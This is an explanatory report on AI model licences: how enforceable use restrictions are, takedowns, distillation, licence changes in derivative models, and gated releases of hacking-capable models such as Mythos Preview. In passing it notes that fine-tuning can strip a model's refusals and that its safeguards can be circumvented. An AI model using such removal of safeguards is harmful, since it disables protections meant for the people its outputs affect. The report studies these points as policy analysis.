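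If copyright protects Heron's weights, Ben has copied them without permission and the developer can sue him. If it doesn't, the developer has a contract with Asha but not with Ben. The developer could sue Asha for leaving out the terms if the licence required her to include them, but that wouldn't stop Ben. OpenRAIL's rule that people must pass on the restrictions therefore works only if everyone in the chain follows it. Ben can still go to prison for fraud, whatever the licence says.

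Developers can fairly easily get users to agree to a licence. American courts generally enforce online terms if the website displays them clearly. Meta and Stability AI require users to click a button before downloading from their official pages. But Henderson and Lemley found that people could use Stable Diffusion through another company's website that displayed no terms.

Even a contract that someone did accept may be invalid. Federal copyright law overrides state law when a state claim amounts to copyright under another name, a rule called preemption. Courts disagree about when this applies to contracts:

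- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court enforced a ban on commercial use of a database, because a contract binds only the two parties and so isn't equivalent to copyright.
- In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), a different appeals court rejected a claim by Genius, a lyrics website whose terms banned copying. Genius didn't own the lyrics, so its terms were an attempt to control copying that only the songs' owners could control.
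- In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a district judge in California ruled that X couldn't use its terms to stop a company from collecting public posts that belonged to X's users.

None of these cases involved AI models, but Henderson and Lemley use them to predict how courts would treat AI companies' terms. They expect bans on building competing models to be the hardest to enforce, because these bans restrict copying of text the developer doesn't own and raise antitrust problems. Bans on impersonating people or writing malware have a better chance, since they protect privacy and safety rather than control copying. Courts are therefore most likely to enforce the clauses that most benefit the public, at least against people who accepted them.

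### What could a developer win?

A developer that hosts its model can close a user's account without going to court. OpenAI did so in January 2024, when a user built a chatbot with its model that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. If users have downloaded the model, the developer would have to ask a court for damages or for an order to stop the use.

Damages for breaking a contract normally depend on the loss to the party that sues. When someone uses a model for fraud, most of the loss falls on the victims, so the developer may struggle to show much loss of its own. A court order to stop is more useful, but only if the developer can identify the user and the user obeys it.

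Other laws are unlikely to help. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that merely using a computer in a forbidden way isn't hacking if the user has lawful access to it. By the same logic, fine-tuning a downloaded model to remove its refusals probably isn't hacking. The Copyright Office concluded in 2024 that getting around a model's safeguards doesn't break the law against circumventing copy protection.

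Large AI companies have another reason not to sue. Many of them trained their models on text from websites whose terms forbade it, and have defended this in court. If a company sued over its own terms and won, it might strengthen the cases against it, and if it lost, everyone would see that they could ignore its licence. As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its responsible-use terms, although people were openly using Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people.

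They recommend that legislators ban harmful uses directly. San Francisco's city attorney took that approach in August 2024, suing companies that ran websites for making such images. The case relied on public law, so it didn't matter who had accepted a licence. California's AI Transparency Act combines licence terms with public law. Developers must require by contract that licensees preserve a model's ability to mark its output as AI-made. If a developer learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then by law stop using the model.

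### The case for unenforceable terms

Supporters of restrictive licences reply that a term can be useful even if nobody sues to enforce it. A hospital or bank will usually follow a licence because its lawyers insist on it. McDuff and colleagues add that new laws take years, while a developer can release a model with restrictions written for its particular weaknesses. For example, a translation model that is good enough for holiday menus may be dangerous for medical records, and a general law can't easily make that distinction.

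Chae and colleagues think developers can also rely on reminders at the point of download, reports from other users, damage to reputation and removal by hosting sites. They would rewrite Apache 2.0 for AI models, with the use policy as part of the licence. This would fix the contradiction in Qwen's terms, but it wouldn't create a copyright where none exists or help a developer find out what people do on their own computers.

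Licences can therefore influence people who care about following rules, but such people were never the main danger, and some terms may deter them from useful work. Henderson and Lemley consider blanket bans on medical diagnosis potentially harmful for this reason. Midjourney, which runs an image generator, once warned in its terms that if users' copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You". Researchers testing whether image models reproduced copyrighted pictures complained that the threat discouraged such work, and Midjourney removed the warning. This is a rare case of outsiders getting a developer to change its terms, which they did through publicity rather than a formal appeal.

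### Takedowns

After the first LLaMA model leaked, Meta made one of the few serious attempts to enforce its rights, sending takedown notices to sites such as GitHub from March 2023. Under American law, a copyright owner can ask a website to remove infringing files, and the site usually does so to avoid being sued. The person who posted the files can object, and the site may then restore them unless the owner goes to court within about two weeks.

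Some recipients of the notices objected. To keep their pages offline, Meta would have had to sue and persuade a judge that it held a copyright in the weights. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta eventually gave up sending notices as the model spread and more people contested them. The notices probably made LLaMA harder to find for a while, but they did not settle whether Meta owned the model.

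Hosting sites can restrict access to a model without settling that question. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes how Hugging Face dealt with GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber trained on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's far-right politics board and then used to post over 30,000 messages there. Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case, and its chief executive at first suggested keeping the model online with warnings but removing the easy-to-use demo. After further discussion on the model's public page, staff blocked access completely.

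Hugging Face also removed a model about Xi Jinping because it broke the licence of the model it was built on. A host can therefore choose to enforce upstream terms against a derivative model, without having to prove a loss or find the user. But it can enforce a clause that restricts political speech as easily as one that prevents fraud, and the person who uploaded the model can't argue the point in court unless somebody sues.

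Models removed from one site often reappear on another. In May 2025 Civitai, a popular site for sharing image and video models, banned models designed to imitate real people, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that users saved more than 5,000 of these models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's rules prohibited sexual content made without consent, but some of the models stayed online for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

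### Distillation

Providers of hosted models also restrict what users do with the outputs. The most contested terms concern distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model thousands or millions of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. OpenAI's terms forbid using its outputs "to develop models that compete with OpenAI", and Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have similar rules.

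Developers ignored these rules from the start. The Stanford researchers who fine-tuned LLaMA in March 2023 used answers from an OpenAI model, and others soon published large collections of such answers for anyone to train on. A company that trains on a published collection may never have had an OpenAI account, so it hasn't agreed to OpenAI's terms. OpenAI also tells users that they own their outputs, which makes it harder for OpenAI to object to how they use them.

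Henderson and Lemley point out that AI companies are inconsistent when they argue that they may train on other people's writing without permission but forbid others to train on text their models produce. The companies probably have no copyright in that text, whereas the writers have copyright in their work.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and the accusation doesn't prove that any company broke a contract. Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique, according to Reuters. One American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with the Chinese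 developers called it one factor among several.

A provider that detects distillation can close the accounts involved, limit requests or stop serving a country, but it can't do much about a model already trained on its outputs. If Moonshot trained Kimi on the outputs of American models, someone who downloads Kimi has still agreed only to Moonshot's terms. Pressure from the US government may therefore protect American developers more than their own contracts do.

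### Does the wording affect misuse?

Kamachee and colleagues checked whether the licences of ten popular open-weight video models mentioned non-consensual sexual imagery. Five of them did. The licences for Stable Video Diffusion and Stable Virtual Camera each had two sections prohibiting it, while the licence for Nvidia's Cosmos had one sentence. The other five licences, including that of Alibaba's Wan 2.x, didn't mention it. None of the ten developers reported a staged release.

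The researchers then counted search results for each model on sites where people share explicit material. They couldn't tell which videos lacked consent, so they used explicit content in general as a rough guide. The counts did not show a consistent link between silence in a licence and misuse. Wan 2.x, whose licence is silent, accounted for 62% of the results for explicit models on Civitai and an archive of the site's models. But on the explicit Reddit forums they searched, Stable Video Diffusion, which has one of the most detailed prohibitions, came first with 46%, ahead of Wan 2.x with 40%.

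Stability AI's image models allow a better comparison because the company released three generations of Stable Diffusion under OpenRAIL licences with similar restrictions. It trained the first on internet images that included pornography, filtered out most of the pornography for the second, and appears to have put it back for the third, SDXL. Searches on Civitai for three explicit terms returned more than 179,000 results for the first generation, 128 for the second and at least 300,000 for the third.

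The filter wasn't responsible for the whole difference, since people made far fewer variants of the second generation for any purpose. The first generation had about one explicit variant for every two ordinary ones, and the second had one for every five. Some users complained that they had abandoned the second generation because it couldn't make explicit images. They could go back to the first. Still, the amount of explicit content fell sharply while the licence restrictions stayed much the same.

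## Do licence terms survive when models are reused?

When people build on a restricted model, the licence they list for their own work often omits the model's restrictions. Programmers who use a restricted model usually publish their code under a permissive licence, and some people who release derivative models replace the original terms. Researchers have traced these changes across hundreds of thousands of projects, but mostly by comparing licence labels, and a changed label doesn't always mean that someone broke a licence.

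### Tracing models into software

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced models from Hugging Face into GitHub projects. In April 2025 they collected the details of 1.6 million models and selected the 9,112 with more than 20 likes. They searched GitHub for Python files that mentioned these models, then analysed each file to check that it called the model rather than just naming it in a comment. This left about 136,000 repositories (project folders), which used 6,999 of the models.

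They then sorted the licences into categories and checked whether each repository had the same category of licence as the model it used. The categories matched 91.9% of the time for models with permissive licences, but only 0.4% of the time for models with AI-specific licences, such as OpenRAIL and Llama's. The rate was 6.7% for non-commercial licences and 25.3% for copyleft licences, an older kind that requires derivative works to carry the same terms.

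Jewitt and colleagues counted 128,568 of the 362,424 links between a model and a repository (35.5%) as licence violations. Of these, 109,214 paired an AI-specific licence on the model with a permissive one on the repository. If those pairings are not counted as violations, the rate falls to 5.3%.

The researchers also tried two other compatibility tables, which list the licences that people can combine. One is from the European Commission's Licensing Assistant, and the other is from *PeaTMOSS* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2024). *PeaTMOSS* had found conflicts in 0.24% of links in its own, smaller sample, but had left 47% of licence pairs unassessed, mostly because the repository had no licence.

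| Compatibility table | Links counted as violations |
|---|---|
| Jewitt and colleagues | 35.5% |
| European Commission | 3.2% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 1.1% |

The lowest figure isn't necessarily the most accurate. Jewitt and colleagues note that the European table doesn't account for AI-specific licences, so it will miss most breaches of them. Their own table overcounts breaches, because it treats nearly every permissively licensed program that uses a model under one of these licences as a violation. They published their data and a prototype of their rules, so anyone can rerun the count.

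In *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied a still stricter rule and found a still higher rate, with at least one conflict in 52% of the chains they traced between software, models and datasets. They counted a conflict whenever the later licence was more permissive than the earlier one on any point. This rule flags MIT-licensed code that uses an Apache 2.0 model, which few programmers would worry about. The researchers reported 60 conflicts to the affected projects. Developers confirmed 11 and had fixed eight of those by publication. The other developers may not have replied, but the 11 confirmed cases are firmer evidence than the 52% figure.

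### A program that names a model

Suppose a model called Heron has a licence that forbids using it for fraud. Like Google's Gemma terms, the licence also requires anyone who passes on the model to include a copy of the licence. Mina writes a program that summarises customer reviews. One line of her code names Heron, and the first time somebody runs the program, a standard software library downloads the weights from Heron's official page. Mina publishes her code on GitHub under the MIT licence, without the weights.

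When Omar downloads and runs the program, he gets the code from Mina and the model from Heron's developer. Mina never gave him the model, so she had no duty to give him its licence, and her MIT licence covers only what she wrote. She has probably not broken any terms, but Jewitt and colleagues' rule would count her project as a violation.

One argument is that AI-specific licences commonly require an application to include the original terms, even if its own code has a different licence. That makes sense for an application that contains the model. But a line of code that calls a model by name doesn't show whether the programmer also distributes the weights.

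| Situation | Changed label | Lost obligation | Forbidden use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mina's MIT code downloads Heron from its official page | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Mina includes Heron's weights but leaves out its licence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Omar keeps a copy of Heron's licence and uses the model for fraud | No | No | Yes |

The audits of applications mainly measure the first column. The second can depend on the licence's wording, since some licences put duties on products as well as on copies. Kimi K2's licence, for example, requires large companies to display the model's name. Someone who runs a model on a server for other people may also have duties, even without sending them the weights.

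*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a paper on detecting truthfulness in language models, shows how researchers can handle licence terms when reusing models. It came with code and results from experiments on Llama, Gemma and other models, but no weights. According to an accompanying note, the Llama and Gemma terms apply to people who redistribute or provide models derived from those families, and readers should not apply one family's duties to another.

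A program's permissive licence probably reflects how programmers normally publish code more than any view about the model it uses. In a preliminary count, Jewitt and colleagues found that 81.5% of repositories that used proprietary hosted services also had permissive licences. A program that sends requests to OpenAI's API can be under the MIT licence, but its users still have to follow OpenAI's terms.

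Even so, Omar may never see Heron's licence, because the library fetches the weights without showing him the page. If the licence also forbids medical advice and Omar works in a clinic, he could break it without knowing, and a court might not hold him to terms he was never shown. Mina has probably done nothing wrong, but her program makes Heron's restrictions less likely to influence or bind anyone.

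### Derivative models

Changed licence labels are more worrying on derivative models. Someone who fine-tunes a model and publishes the full weights is redistributing an altered copy, so redistribution duties clearly matter.

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and compared the licences of parent models with those of models made from them. The licences differed in 14.98% of 320,065 such pairs.

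Laufer and colleagues ordered the 20 most common licences so that 84% of licence changes between models and their derivatives went from an earlier licence to a later one. Gemma's terms came first, followed by two Llama licences and two from the OpenRAIL family, and derivative models tended to move away from these. Derivatives that dropped Gemma's terms most often adopted Apache 2.0 or MIT, permissive licences that lack Gemma's ban on uses such as sexual chatbots.

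Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers feel more pressure to be open than fear of being sued. Carelessness could also explain some of the licence changes. The page describing a derivative model is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives have pages with wording such as "automatically generated". Developers who spend little time on documentation may also give little thought to the licence.

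The other 85% of pairs kept the same licence, but many of the parent models had permissive licences, so this figure doesn't measure how many restrictions survived. A change of licence doesn't always mean that a restriction was lost either, because the study recorded only one licence per model and some models have two sets of terms. According to Chae and colleagues, DeepSeek's distilled models are subject to both the MIT licence and the licences of the models they were built on. If such a model's label mentions only MIT, the older terms appear to have been dropped.

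### Missing licence texts

People also neglect the main condition of permissive licences, keeping the required notices. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, looked for licence texts and copyright notices in the files of 4,077 models with permissive labels. Only 171 (4.2%) included the full licence text, and only 132 (3.2%) also had a notice naming the copyright holder. Among 16,408 permissively licensed applications on GitHub, 74.2% had both.

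Large organisations did no better. Of 462 permissively labelled models and datasets from 15 of the most-followed organisations on Hugging Face, only seven had both. The difference between the two sites probably arises because GitHub projects conventionally keep the licence in a separate file, whereas Hugging Face treats it mainly as a label on the model's page.

The researchers searched only files whose names suggested they might contain a licence, so they checked their results against full scans of a sample of 364 models. They had missed the licence completely in eight of these, far too few to explain the result.

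They call this "permissive washing" and warn that without the licence text, the permission itself becomes legally ambiguous. That may overstate the danger. A developer that uploads its own model isn't bound by the conditions it sets for others, and a label that names Apache 2.0 makes its intention fairly clear. If copyright doesn't protect weights, there may be no infringement. The practical problem is for people who want to follow the rules, because they have no notice to pass on.

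Jewitt and colleagues also examined 2,104 links from the few fully documented models to applications. They found that the application repeated the model's copyright notice in 5.75% of cases. Many of these applications may only name the model, as Mina's does, and so have no notice to keep. The search also required an exact match, apart from punctuation and capitals, so it would have missed a reworded notice.

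Keeping a notice takes little effort and doesn't restrict what anyone can do, yet even the companies that publish the models often omit it. Some restrictive terms therefore probably disappear through neglect rather than a deliberate attempt to escape them.

### Licence laundering

A model's licence can also hide problems with its training data. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application. It uses "licence laundering" for cases where the original terms disappear along the way, or where something with no licence acquires one.

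In 62.3% of the chains, at least one link had no recognisable licence. The text model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which 1,656 applications in the study use, is labelled Apache 2.0. Its developers list 21 training datasets, but the label doesn't show that nine of these have no declared licence, or that three require people to share derivative works on the same terms.

In chains where every licence was known, permissive terms survived from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, while every category with stronger obligations survived less than 7% of the time. AI-specific licences survived in 55.8% of steps from dataset to model, but in only 4.2% of steps from model to application. For example, 314 of 321 applications using StarCoder, a code-writing model with an OpenRAIL licence, had no AI-specific licence label.

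That 4.2% is about ten times the 0.4% in the 2025 audit, although some of the same researchers ran both studies. The later study included only models whose developers declare their training data, about 7.1% of those on Hugging Face, and it counted licences differently. Both rates are very low, but they differ too much to treat either as a precise measure of compliance.

"Laundering" also suggests an intent to deceive, which nobody can infer from labels. Jewitt and colleagues acknowledge that they tracked labels rather than legal status, and whether a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it is still unsettled. Either way, they are right that a developer that needs people to obey a restriction should add a contract or gated access, rather than expect others to keep the label when they reuse its model.

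### What people download

Restrictions matter more if they apply to the models people use most. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used Hugging Face's internal records to analyse 2.2 billion downloads from the site between June 2020 and August 2025. Several of the researchers work for Hugging Face. To reduce repeats, they counted at most one download of a model per user per day. They gathered licence and gating details for 2,875 of the most popular models, which accounted for about half of all downloads.

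Gated models accounted for about 3.6% of downloads in 2025. For 2.4% of downloads, users only had to accept conditions, and for the other 1.2% they also had to share information. These figures leave out ungated copies, so they understate the reach of models that were first released behind a gate. Three organisations that mostly repackage other developers' models, for instance by compressing them, accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads.

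The share of models with use restrictions depends heavily on what researchers count. The table compares three of the counts with a newer one from *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025).

| What the researchers counted | Permissive or open-source | With use restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed models, 2025 (McDuff and colleagues) | 61.5% | 12.1% |
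| Licensed models, April 2025 (Jewitt and colleagues) | 62.8% | 19.0% |
| Downloads, 2025 (Longpre and colleagues) | 55.1% | 9.7% |
| 500 most downloaded models, January 2026 (Chae and colleagues) | 61.4% | 21.2% |

The first two rows cover the same site at about the same time, so the researchers must have drawn their categories differently. In the third row, models with no documented licence account for another 31.2% of downloads. If those models were excluded, the share with use restrictions would be about 14%. The fourth row counts each of the 500 models equally, however often people downloaded it.

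Restrictive licences fell from 24% in January 2024 to 12.1%, but Hugging Face grew so quickly that the number of models with them nearly doubled, from 41,700 to about 79,000. McDuff and colleagues' description of these licences as increasingly popular is therefore true of their number but not their share.

Longpre and colleagues contradict themselves about whether licences with acceptable use policies are becoming more common. Their table shows these licences falling from 14.5% of downloads in 2023 to 9.7% in both 2024 and 2025. Yet one of their chart captions describes them as the main replacement for open licences, and their discussion lists licences with use conditions among the things that increased. The caption may be right about the whole period since 2020, because such licences were rare before Stable Diffusion came out in 2022. But the table doesn't show an increase since 2023, or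 a steep decline in open licences, which made up 54.1% of downloads in 2023 and 55.1% in 2025.

### Do restrictive terms reduce reuse?

It is hard to tell from download counts how restrictions affect a model's popularity, because people also choose models for other reasons, including quality, size and the developer's reputation. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has a long list of forbidden uses, was the second most downloaded of the models uploaded to Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, behind DeepSeek-R1. A model can become popular despite restrictions, though Stable Diffusion 1.5 might have been more popular without them.

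Restrictive licences also often come with gated access, so it is hard to tell which of the two deters users. *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* (2025) covers the release terms of 45 medical models. Of the six with community licences like Llama's, four were gated. Some models with permissive licences also have restrictions that a researcher who looked only at the licence would miss. Prov-GigaPath has a permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but access is gated and users must agree to use it only for research. HuatuoGPT-o1 also has a permissive licence, but its developers restricted clinical and commercial use in a separate ethical statement.

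Downloads are also a poor measure of use. *The ATOM Report* (2026) explains that a company can download a model once and serve it to a huge number of customers, while automated software tests download the same small model repeatedly. Tests of one popular program for running language models used to download a small version of Meta's OPT every time, although hardly anyone used that model for real work. Hugging Face's figures also leave out downloads from other sites, such as ModelScope.

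A better study would follow changes over time. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) does this for the release of LLaMA, but not for the terms attached to it. It uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in a similar group that wasn't. Language-model researchers outside Meta became more active on GitHub after the release, though the paper disclaims strong causal conclusions.

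Researchers could use the same method to measure a licence's effect if a developer changed the terms of a published model without changing its weights or access gate. They could compare the model's downloads and derivatives with those of similar models whose terms stayed the same. Even a clear drop wouldn't show that total reuse had fallen, because a company that gives up Llama over its licence may switch to Qwen.

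None of these audits measured whether the licence had prevented any harm. They look only at people who used a model, so they miss the clearest successes of use restrictions, such as a bank that reads a licence, decides that its project is forbidden and drops the idea. They are also likely to miss the worst failures, because a fraudster who ignores the licence is unlikely to publish the code.

McDuff and colleagues, who support these licences, describe the tools for checking whether people obey them as "severely lacking". Software can scan public code for restricted models, but it can't easily tell what people do with them. The researchers suggest public channels for reporting violations, fingerprints in models and watermarks in their outputs. Even with a reliable watermark, someone would have to find the harmful output and work out who made it.

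## Have restricted releases given cyber defenders a head start?

Hackers can ignore a licence, so in 2026 the developers of the models best at hacking relied on gated access instead. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public for 63 days while selected organisations used it to look for flaws in their software. OpenAI gave verified defenders versions of its models that refused fewer requests. Defenders found thousands of serious flaws, but fixing them took much longer than finding them. Outsiders can count the fixes only in open-source software, where maintainers had patched 6% of the reported flaws by late May, two and a half weeks before the public got a comparable model.

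### Who got access

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and offered it only to members of Project Glasswing. *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The partners used the model through Anthropic's API or a cloud company, so they never received the weights.

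A week later, in April, OpenAI announced that it would expand its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The programme had started in February, and individuals could join by submitting a photo of a government identity document (Willison, 2026, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*). OpenAI offered the most thoroughly vetted members GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that it had trained to refuse less security work and to analyse programs without their source code. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI warns that customers may face limits if it can't see what they do, for example because they reach the model through another company's platform.

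On 7 May OpenAI set out three levels of access to its next model in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

| Version | Safeguards | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | General use |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Fewer refusals for verified defenders | Reviewing code, analysing malware, checking patches |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Fewest refusals, with stricter verification and monitoring | Authorised test attacks on an organisation's own systems |

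In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a demonstration attack that exploits a published flaw. The standard version refuses and offers safer help, while the Trusted Access version writes the demonstration. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber will try the attack on a live system. Trusted Access still blocks requests to steal passwords, deploy malware or attack other people's systems. From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models had to protect their accounts against phishing, since anyone who stole an approved account would get past the identity check.

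OpenAI restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it intended to be more permissive than the public GPT-5.5 but not much more capable, so an attacker who got round the public model's safeguards would have had roughly the same capability. Anthropic withheld its more capable model from the public. OpenAI also let defenders apply for access, and said it didn't want to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Anthropic chose organisations by how much depended on their software, and gave much less detail than OpenAI about what it monitored.

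Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing on 2 June. Many worked in fields that the original group had barely covered, such as power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, so some may have started later than 2 June.

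The defender-first period ended on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. In May, it had said it would release such a model once it had much stronger safeguards, and on 2 June it said it had not yet developed them. It did not promise to wait until its partners had patched a given share of the flaws.

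### Was the model dangerous enough to restrict?

Mythos Preview was clearly better at hacking than the models before it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

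Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network also had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

To break into a system, an attacker has to find a flaw and then develop an exploit, a working way to use it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) assesses these skills separately. It combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, and estimates that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

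Some sceptics had concluded that GPT-5.5 was just as good as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI explains that they were often relying on results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or on tests where both models had scored nearly the maximum. The difference became clearer with harder tests and with the version that partners received.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Public records of serious flaws at 21 notable organisations exceeded their 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had given its partners a lot of free computing, and they might have found many of the same flaws by spending as much on an older model. The security start-up AISLE says even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program.

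The strongest reason for doubt comes from curl, a heavily audited open-source program for transferring data. Its maintainers had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview produced five findings, only one of which was a real security flaw, and it was minor. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was more advanced at finding problems than earlier tools. This was an unusually hard test because those tools had already caught the easier flaws, but it suggests they were good.

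If Epoch AI is right, the restriction withheld more from attackers than from defenders. Attackers need working exploits, which Mythos Preview was particularly good at writing, whereas defenders outside Glasswing could already find many flaws with public models. Those defenders still missed out on a model that could confirm suspected flaws by writing exploits for them, which reduces the time wasted on false alarms. Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security officer, mentions this benefit in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Another person quoted in the article found that the model needed less detailed instructions than its predecessors, which would help unskilled attackers as well as busy defenders.

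Restricting Mythos may have done little to delay the most skilled attackers. An analysis from CEPA, a foreign-policy institute, argues that the major intelligence services have probably had similar capabilities for years, and that Mythos mainly makes them cheaper. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, when a state already has an adequate substitute, restriction is worthwhile only if the misuse and irreversible losses it prevents outweigh what defenders lose.

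### People outside the programme got in

Bloomberg reported on 21 April that members of a private online group had gained access to Mythos Preview without permission. According to The Next Web, they had been using it regularly and gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Fortune (2026) adds that they had not used it for cyberattacks. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems, and said it had no evidence that its own core systems were affected.

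The demonstration is fairly strong evidence that the group got in, although Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating. People other than the approved partners were apparently using the model within two weeks of the launch. We can't infer from one curious group how quickly a criminal gang or a foreign government would get in. Unlike the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model, this access was reversible, because Anthropic could cut the group off once it had identified the accounts.

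### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone has checked and reported it, the software's maintainers have written a patch and users have installed it.

The first step, finding flaws, went very fast. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws (those rated high or critical). One partner, the internet company Cloudflare, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

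Mozilla provides the clearest example of a head start because it fixed the flaws it found. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla writes and distributes the browser's patches itself, so it doesn't have to wait for another organisation. Outsiders know roughly how many flaws most other partners found, but not how many they fixed.

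The public record is better for open-source software. Anthropic used Mythos Preview and other models to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and publishes the totals on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The May figures below come from the update and from a copy of the dashboard's text posted by Openwall (2026), an open-source security project.

| Step | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Models flagged possible flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
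| Reviewers checked them | 1,752 (only those the model rated serious) | 6,376 |
| Reviewers confirmed them as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Anthropic or a security firm reported flaws to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Maintainers released a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Users installed the patch | No count | No count |

The numbers don't fall at every step because some reports go straight to maintainers without an outside review. In November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reported flaws had skipped that review, and some of those may be false alarms. Security firms had reported only 1,862 of the flaws they had confirmed. Some of the rest were duplicates, but many were waiting because there were too few people to write the reports.

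On 9 June, the day the window closed, VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws and attacks, could still find only 1,596 reported flaws among the 23,019 candidates. Anthropic had given three reasons for the low number of patches in May: maintainers normally had 90 days to act, Anthropic was probably missing some patches released without an announcement, and maintainers already had too much work. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

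By November, the 90-day period had expired for every flaw that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, so it explains much less of why flaws remained unpatched. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those 1,596 flaws, only 39% of them would have been fixed. Between May and November, Anthropic's models flagged about 91 possible flaws a day, while maintainers patched about three. At that rate, patching the flaws already reported would take almost four years, though maintainers will reject some of them.

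In May Anthropic said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average can cover only the 75 flaws that maintainers had already patched, out of the 530 serious ones it had reported. Quick fixes appear first, so the average for all 530 was probably much longer.

### Why the published counts disagree

VulnCheck gave a much bleaker account in November. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. The total of 5,083 is almost exactly the number that Anthropic's dashboard lists as reported, but the dashboard lists 629 of them as patched, nearly three times VulnCheck's count.

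VulnCheck took its figures from Anthropic's ledger, a public list with an entry for each flaw that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Anthropic names the flaw and the affected project there only after a delay, usually about 45 days from the patch, to give users time to update. This delay probably explains much of the difference, since a recent patch could appear in the dashboard's total before the ledger shows the flaw as fixed. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck found a similar mismatch in September, with 421 patches on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger, and suspected that Anthropic had not reviewed the ledger carefully.

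The trend also depends on the source. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) points out that the ledger gained only 15 fixes after September, while Anthropic's models flagged nearly 12,000 more possible flaws. The dashboard gained 208 patches in the same period, which is still a small number but about fourteen times as many.

| Figure | Software covered | What it counts |
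|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Partners' own software | Serious flaws found by May, fixed or not |
| 271 | Firefox | Flaws found and fixed in one version |
| 629 | Open-source projects | Reported flaws with a patch by November |
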